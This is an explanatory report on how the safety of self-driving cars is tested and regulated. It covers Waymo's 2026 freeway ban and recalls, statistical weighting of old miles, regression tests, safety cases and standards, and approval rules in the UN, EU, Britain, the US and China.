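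The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. The DMV told KQED for *'Hazard to Public Safety'* that the driverless freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, even after earlier restrictions and corrective measures. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban covers both commercial service and driverless testing and lasts until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix.

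Waymo also paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November, the company filed a recall of all 4,488 vehicles but did not yet have a final remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

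The favourable crash comparison is irrelevant to this ban because its human benchmark excludes freeways. A collision count would also have missed the problem on any road, because the cars endangered workers but happened not to hit them.

The 13 incidents from April and May were also clustered on three days, because several cars with the same software reached similar closures within hours. Like scenarios that share a junction, they are weaker evidence than 13 independent incidents would be. The number of different closures that the cars handled correctly would be better evidence of whether a fix works.

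Both recall reports describe a conflict between sensible goals. At the school bus, keeping out of the bus's way took priority over waiting. On the freeway, avoiding other hazards sometimes took priority over staying out of the construction zone. A car could pass a separate test for each goal and still fail when the goals conflict, much as a car trained with oncoming traffic and with pedestrians, but never with both at once, could fail when it meets them together.

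A second recall on 19 November concerned intersections where police direct the traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car followed an officer's directions, something then briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished installing the fix for this fault on 6 November. A test that kept the officer in plain view would have missed it as well.

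### Which old miles still count

Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. Those miles could not have revealed the school-bus fault, which first appeared with the August release. They may have remained good evidence about the braking hardware or the detection of ordinary cars. How strongly earlier miles support a claim therefore depends on the claim and on what the company has changed since.

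Statisticians can give old data a reduced weight, using a method called a power prior. If *w* is a weight between 0 and 1, the estimated crash rate is roughly

(new crashes + *w* × old crashes) / (new miles + *w* × old miles)

Waymo's record contains about 157 injury crashes in 220.6 million miles. Suppose a new release then has eight injury crashes in its first 5 million miles:

| Weight of the old miles | Estimated injury crashes per million miles |
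|---|---|
| 1 (nothing important has changed) | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 0 (the release is a new system) | 1.60 |

Giving the old miles full weight almost completely hides a crash rate that may have doubled. If the release were as safe as its predecessors, eight or more crashes would occur only about 3% of the time, so the company should investigate. Giving the old miles no weight makes the estimate very uncertain, because it then depends on eight crashes. No formula can supply the weight *w*, so engineers have to justify it from what they changed. They should not be too confident in that judgment, because in the August release a change to how the cars predicted other road users affected the cars' behavior around school buses.

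The 220 million miles also span many releases, so they are better evidence about how Waymo develops and checks its software than about any single version. A company whose past releases nearly all had low crash rates will probably produce another good one. But that record includes the August 2025 release, so a good overall record doesn't rule out a serious fault in one release.

Waymo's injury-crash rate varies fairly little between cities, from 0.57 per million miles in Phoenix to 0.93 in Atlanta, whereas the human benchmark varies from 2.03 in Phoenix to 7.25 in San Francisco. This suggests that miles driven in existing cities help predict the overall rate in a new American city of the same kind. They are much less useful for predicting performance in snow, which the data on Waymo's hub hardly include, or under unfamiliar traffic rules.

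### Regression tests

Developers can't wait for a new release to drive millions of miles after every change, so they first run regression tests, which check that it still handles what the old one handled. They keep a library of scenarios, including past failures, and run both versions through it in simulation. If the old version passes a scenario and the new one fails, engineers investigate before the release reaches passengers. As in the Michigan tests, they run each scenario several times.

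Developers have to run the whole scenario library after a change, not just the scenarios that seem related to it. An engineer changing the prediction software in August 2025 might reasonably have tested merging and junctions but skipped school buses.

Testers should also create variations of each past failure. For the school bus, they could change the direction from which the car approaches, the number of lanes, how long the bus waits and whether other drivers pass it. Someone other than the engineers writing the fix should keep some of these variations hidden from them. If the fix works on the original incidents but not on the hidden variations, it is too narrow.

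### What a staged expansion can detect

Companies also limit the harm from unknown faults by expanding in steps. Waymo starts with closed-course trials and then tests in phases on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). California requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy light vehicles, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026).

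A simple calculation shows which problems such a stage is likely to reveal. If an event occurs on average once every *m* miles, the chance of at least one in *d* miles is 1 − e^(−*d*/*m*), provided the events are independent:

| Event | 50,000 miles | 2 million miles | 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault that occurs every 10,000 miles | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Injury crash at the human benchmark rate | 18% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
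| School-bus citation at the autumn 2025 rate | 4% | 81% | nearly 100% |
| Death at the national average rate | 0.05% | 2% | 63% |

A 50,000-mile stage is useful for finding frequent faults, such as a car that freezes at a certain kind of junction. It gives almost no evidence of whether the car has fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, because even an average human would have an 82% chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

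The middle column is about one week of driving for Waymo's fleet in autumn 2025. A fleet that large reveals rare faults quickly, but only by exposing the public to them. The cars drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known school-bus case and the end of the repair. A company can reduce this exposure by installing each release on a small part of the fleet first, but 5% of the cars would take 20 weeks to drive the 2 million miles that the whole fleet drives in one.

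Driving more miles doesn't help if the road testing happens at the wrong time. If a company tests a software release only in July, its cars will encounter hardly any stopped school buses, however far they drive.

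## Safety cases and approval rules

Held-out tests, simulator studies and crash records each support a different part of the claim that a car is safe. Developers and regulators increasingly combine this evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The nuclear, railway and offshore oil industries used safety cases long before companies sold rides in driverless cars.

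A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. "The car yields to pedestrians on the crosswalk in daylight" is a claim, and a file of 480 test results is evidence. The argument is the reason those results support the claim, for instance that the tester took the scenarios from recorded traffic and the developers had no access to them. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the smaller claims it depends on below, and the evidence at the bottom.

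### A safety case for the left turn

The main claim for the running example is that the learned controller turns left safely in its operational design domain. Nobody can test this claim until the developer defines the domain and "safely". The domain, as in the earlier test plan, covers four cities in daylight and on dry roads. "Safely" will mean no more crashes per crossing than human drivers have in Oregon, about one in two million.

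Suppose the controller completes all 480 tests with familiar behaviour at the 24 new junctions without a collision. As calculated earlier, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is then about 3%. The held-out result enters near the bottom of the tree, as evidence that the controller fails in fewer than 3% of such turns in the simulator. A claim about real streets needs at least five more claims:

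| Further claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios represent real left turns | Recordings from randomly chosen junctions | New recordings show many cyclists on the crosswalk, and the tests had none |
| No information about the test junctions leaked | Drive logs, map records and a list of every version tested | A training drive went through a test junction |
| The simulator predicts what happens on the road | The same scenarios in simulation and on a track | Real oncoming drivers brake later than simulated ones |
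| The fallback works | Tests with failed sensors, lost connections and busy remote assistants | The car stops across the oncoming lanes |
| The cars run the software that the tester examined | Version records and regression tests | An update to another part of the software changes how the car yields |

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a discovery that either shows a claim is false or just removes the reason for believing it. For example, developers may find that the training data includes a drive through a junction used in the test. The controller may still be as safe as claimed, but the test no longer supports the claim, and the developers have to repeat the test elsewhere. Listing the likely defeaters before the test makes them harder to explain away afterwards.

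All five claims have to hold at once. An assessor who is 95% sure of each claim would be about 77% sure of all five if the doubts are independent, and could be as little as 75% sure if they are not.

Even if all five were certain, the main claim would not follow, because a failure rate of 3% is about 63,000 times the Oregon crash rate. If the controller failed that often, the fallback would have to keep all but one in 63,000 failures from causing a crash, and no developer could show that by testing. With only this evidence, the developer should make a smaller claim, for example that ten cars with trained safety drivers can make left turns at these junctions for three months. That claim depends mostly on the safety drivers, so the case needs evidence of how quickly they react when the car starts a bad turn.

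A safety case can also fail because the people writing it set out to confirm that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. A company with a good crash record could make the same mistake, so it should pay someone outside the project to look for reasons the safety case might be wrong.

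### Arguments about learned components

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) builds the safety argument for a learned component in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the guidance in 2021.

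The guidance uses the example of a car that has to stop for people at a crossing. In the first two stages, developers turn that duty into a requirement for the learned component, such as identifying pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away. They must then justify their data as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The developers must not have access to the verification data, which correspond to the sealed test set in the left-turn plan. In the last stage, they install the component in the car and check that the assumptions still hold in use.

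AMLAS makes leakage part of the safety argument instead of a detail in a test report. But it takes the whole car's safety requirements as given. If the hazard analysis left out the case of a motorcycle hidden behind a van, the component could meet every requirement and the car could still hit the motorcycle.

The method also works best when a component has a definable job. A pure end-to-end system may have no separate pedestrian detector to test. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises official papers on vehicle rules, Japan raised related concerns at a UN working group in October 2026. It was concerned that engineers have limited insight into how such a system reaches a decision, may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, and may struggle to find the cause of a crash. Japan proposed identifying the main problems first and then deciding whether end-to-end systems need their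 own requirements.

Aurora, a self-driving truck company, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. To support that claim, Aurora argues that the vehicles drive proficiently, respond safely to faults, and withstand foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. It also argues that the company keeps correcting safety problems and is trustworthy. A held-out left-turn test would support only the claim about proficient driving. Outsiders can use the outline to check whether Aurora has left out a topic, but they would need the underlying evidence to judge whether the trucks are safe.

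### What the standards require for unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in glare. It classifies scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers must test the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They choose the acceptable level of risk themselves and must justify it.

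ISO 34502 (2022) is a scenario-based testing framework that derives scenarios from disturbances to the car's perception, the surrounding traffic and the control of the vehicle. Under this framework, the car should avoid any crash that a competent and careful human driver could foresee and prevent. Its stated scope is limited-access highways, so a developer can borrow the method to test a left turn but can't cite compliance as evidence about a city junction. ISO 34503 (2023) and ISO 34504 (2024) standardise how developers describe operational design domains and label scenarios. This makes scenario catalogues easier to compare, but two companies can still omit the same scenario.

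ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles, including the independence of datasets. Abbaspour and colleagues consider existing standards too general on datasets and propose turning each desired property into a measurable requirement that engineers can trace from a safety goal to test evidence. For the left turn, "enough night-time data" might become "2,000 turns at night with a pedestrian, from at least 50 junctions". A reviewer could check the data against that requirement, but someone would still have to justify the numbers.

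UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, is the standard that deals most directly with safety cases. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, the safety expert who commented on Waymo's San Francisco outage. The standard lists topics that a safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving. Developers have to keep collecting evidence after deployment to deal with unknown hazards. They choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements meant to show whether a claim in the safety case has stopped being true.

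Some indicators separate crashes from normal driving better than others. A European Commission paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested several on the American SHRP2 recordings, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the indicator ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. Neither indicator would necessarily detect a car that passes a stopped school bus while keeping well clear of everyone.

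### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains where each is meant to be used. UN Regulation 185 is for places where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, and the participating countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which must write it into their own law before it is binding.

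The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the effective date. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026. The regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of the countries object. As of early December 2026, it did not yet apply, and individual countries could still opt out.

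Both sets of rules require a car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer has to show this in a safety case, using simulation, track tests and road tests. Authorities also audit the manufacturer's safety management system, which is its procedures for finding and correcting hazards. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls this a "safety assurance" approach, instead of one based on stated performance figures. UN News (2026) adds that simulators have to meet strict credibility criteria.

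The manufacturer chooses most of the scenarios and has to explain how they cover the situations its cars can reasonably be expected to meet. An assessor then runs confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal on how to choose these tests. The assessor would choose them using the system description and the claims in the safety case. The assessor could test inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain, and could run tests in simulation.

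SAE International, an engineering association, proposed in April 2026 letting assessors also identify situations missing from the manufacturer's tests and request more evidence under agreed protocols, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would help fill gaps in a scenario catalogue. But the assessor would tell the manufacturer about the missing situation first, so the additional test wouldn't be held out.

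The draft guidance is weaker on sample sizes. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a proposal that encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios but removes references to statistical methods for choosing that number. Under that wording, a company could explain why it ran 500 left turns without calculating what failure rate those tests rule out.

Some of the problems from San Francisco are still listed for a second phase of work, with draft amendments due by January 2029. Britain has asked what a car should do when expected remote help doesn't arrive. Another group postponed deciding how to treat a collision with a stopped driverless car when the place it stopped may have contributed. Britain also found that Regulation 185 contains some requirements without instructions for assessing them.

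### The European Union

The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles include a minimum list of tests. The manufacturer has to add scenarios for other foreseeable dangers. The approval authority chooses combinations of speeds, positions and other values, and can request more scenarios. It has to conduct or witness the minimum tests itself, and a manufacturer can't get approval with simulation alone. The authority may withhold its chosen values until the day of the test, but the rules don't require it to.

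The minimum list includes crossroads with and without approaching vehicles, and pedestrian crossings with and without pedestrians. It doesn't specifically require a left turn across oncoming traffic while someone is on the crosswalk. An authority would have to add that combination to test the running example.

Two of Song and colleagues' interviewees, one of whom works for a company that tests vehicles for others, described certification tests that a vehicle may have to repeat after failing, which makes quick diagnosis and repair important. If the authority repeats the same scenario with the same values, a pass may show only that the engineers fixed that case. The authority should change the values for the second attempt.

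The EU also requires that the car not increase overall risk compared with manual driving, and that the manufacturer make the same comparison for each safety-relevant scenario. For overall risk, the rules suggest a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer can justify a different measure. A company would need about 30 million hours without a death to show this with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure calculation. At an assumed average of 20 mph, Waymo's 220.6 million miles come to about 11 million hours. The limit is therefore useful as a design target, but a manufacturer can't use driving experience to show before launch that a car meets it.

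The criterion for hidden pedestrians is more concrete. If someone steps out from behind an obstacle, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The rule doesn't require the car to avoid every such collision, some of which would be physically impossible to prevent.

The rules also cover failures of remote assistance, and the tests should confirm that a car doesn't disrupt traffic by stopping too often. But a manufacturer could address both by testing one car at a time, which would miss a backlog like the one in San Francisco.

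The EU caps registrations at 1,500 a year for each type of driverless vehicle, which limits the damage an undiscovered fault could do. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* prepares to lift this cap for automated valet parking, where the car drives at no more than 30 km/h, but not for robotaxis that turn left across city traffic.

### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how its self-driving car behaves. The car needs government authorisation, and the government must publish a statement of safety principles that aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act makes it a crime for the company to withhold certain safety information and provides for independent inspectors to investigate incidents. The government plans to bring the whole system into force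 in the second half of 2027, so the detailed test procedures are not yet settled.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but not whether software can identify a safe gap in oncoming traffic. NHTSA runs no driving test before deployment. It collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order recalls. On 31 July 2026 it began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and construction zones.

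In California, a company also needs a permit from the DMV to test or deploy driverless cars, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The required test mileage exposes a car to whatever happens on the road, but no examiner has to test it on difficult left turns. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company has to pass it on to the DMV. These notices can alert the DMV to a problem like the school-bus violations even if nobody crashes.

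China already requires government approval for cars with automated driving and is preparing a mandatory national standard. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will have more detailed requirements than the UN rules for Level 3 cars, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 cars, which need no driver within their operational design domain. 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, adds that in June the draft was complete and going through approval. The standard includes standardised test scenarios, which developers will know in advance unless testers vary the details.

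| Rules | Who chooses the tests | Withheld from the developer? | What authorities examine | Reports after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Manufacturer; assessor adds confirmatory tests | Not required | Safety case, safety management, simulator | Critical events promptly, follow-up within 30 days where required, annual data |
| EU 2022/1426 | Minimum list; manufacturer and authority add to it | Authority may withhold its values | Safety concept, safety management, simulator | Serious collisions at once, faults that need a remedy within a month, annual data |
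| UK Act | Still to be settled | Still to be settled | Car, responsible company and, for driverless services, operator | Safety information and incidents; details to follow |
| US federal | Developer | No government driving test | Defects, usually after deployment | Crashes and safety defects |
| California | Developer, within the mileage rules | No | Permit application and test record | Collisions, police notices and service data |
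| China | National standard, still in approval in June | Standard scenarios known in advance | Likely to follow the UN model | Likely to follow the UN model |

None of these regimes requires a sealed set of junctions like the one in the left-turn plan. The EU comes closest because an authority chooses the test values, but its tests may take place on a familiar track or at junctions where the developers have already driven.

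### Approval before or after deployment

Supporters of prior approval argue that the public shouldn't be the first to discover a fault. An approval authority can refuse a car with a poor safety case, whereas a recall usually comes after something has gone wrong, as it did with the school buses.

Supporters of self-certification reply that an approval test can't reveal rare faults. A long approval process also delays improvements, and it may reassure people more than the evidence justifies. Waymo built its good injury record without a federal driving test, although it needed state permits in California.

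Neither side's best evidence settles whether companies should need prior federal approval. Waymo's record shows that a careful company can do well without it, but not what a careless one would do. An approval test might have missed the school-bus fault, since the fault appeared only after a software update.

The power to stop a service quickly may matter more than the test before launch. California's DMV could bar Waymo from freeways two days after the Highway 101 incident because Waymo needed a DMV permit to operate. A country can give a regulator this power under either system.

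### How safe is safe enough

An average human driver and a careful one are quite different standards. A company's system could perform better than the average driver and still have crashes that nearly any attentive driver would avoid.

The UN rules use a careful driver as the standard, but they don't define that driver numerically. Draft guidance leaves manufacturers to explain how they define and apply the comparison. One company might model a driver who brakes within a second of seeing a pedestrian, and another might allow a second and a half. At 30 mph, the slower driver travels almost 7 metres further before braking. Authorities will have to compare such assumptions, or the same rules will permit different levels of safety.

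In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation argued for a modest safety threshold. In most of the futures they modelled, introducing self-driving cars that were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect, because the cars came into use earlier and kept improving. The argument depends on that improvement and on people continuing to accept the cars. If a series of early crashes led to a long ban, a higher initial threshold might save more lives.

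Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, pedestrians on the crosswalk did not choose to take on the risk it poses. That is a good reason to protect pedestrians separately, even when total injuries fall.

### An average or a limit for each group

Suppose that over a certain distance, human drivers would injure 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians, while driverless cars would injure 20 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total injuries fall by 40%, but injuries to pedestrians rise by a third. A regulator who considers only total injuries would approve the cars, but one who limits each group's injuries to the number human drivers would cause would not.

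The EU's second criterion would probably reveal this problem, because the manufacturer also has to compare risks in each safety-relevant scenario. But comparing risks by scenario could still miss risks to particular groups of people. A car might be safe at crosswalks on average and still detect wheelchair users poorly.

Limits for every group are difficult to apply because some groups appear in very few crashes. If human drivers would average two crashes with wheelchair users over the same distance, an equally dangerous fleet would have a 14% chance of having none. Requiring proof from road crashes for every group would effectively ban all new systems, but ignoring groups with too little data would leave some people unprotected. For small groups, regulators therefore need direct tests of detection and yielding as well as crash records.

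### When retraining needs a new approval

Sandhu and colleagues explain that the UN rules assume a car's driving software won't change itself while the car is in use. The EU's 2022 rules only require a manufacturer to document its data processing if it uses continuous learning. The harder case is when a developer retrains a controller centrally and sends the new version to the whole fleet.

A strict rule would require new approval after every retraining, because learned behaviour can change in places the engineers didn't intend, as it did in the school-bus case. But the rule would delay the repair. At two million miles a week, a three-month review would leave the faulty version on the road for about 26 million miles, unless the company suspended its service.

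The Netherlands proposed a lighter approach in October 2026. Authorities would audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, but would not need to renew approval for each model update. This suits a company that releases software every few weeks. But it relies on the audit to predict the quality of future releases, and a company with good procedures can still release a bad update.

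American medical device regulators use an intermediate solution. A manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan that specifies which changes it may make to a learned model and how it will test them. Changes outside the plan need a new review. For the left turn, the plan might allow retraining on more junctions in the same four cities, provided the new version passes the full regression library and a fresh sealed test. Driving in a fifth city or at night would need a new approval.

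The amount of changed code is a poor guide to which updates need review. It would be better for people to review every regression test scenario in which the old and new versions of the controller act differently, even if both pass. If the versions differ in 40 of 10,000 left turns, people can review all 40.
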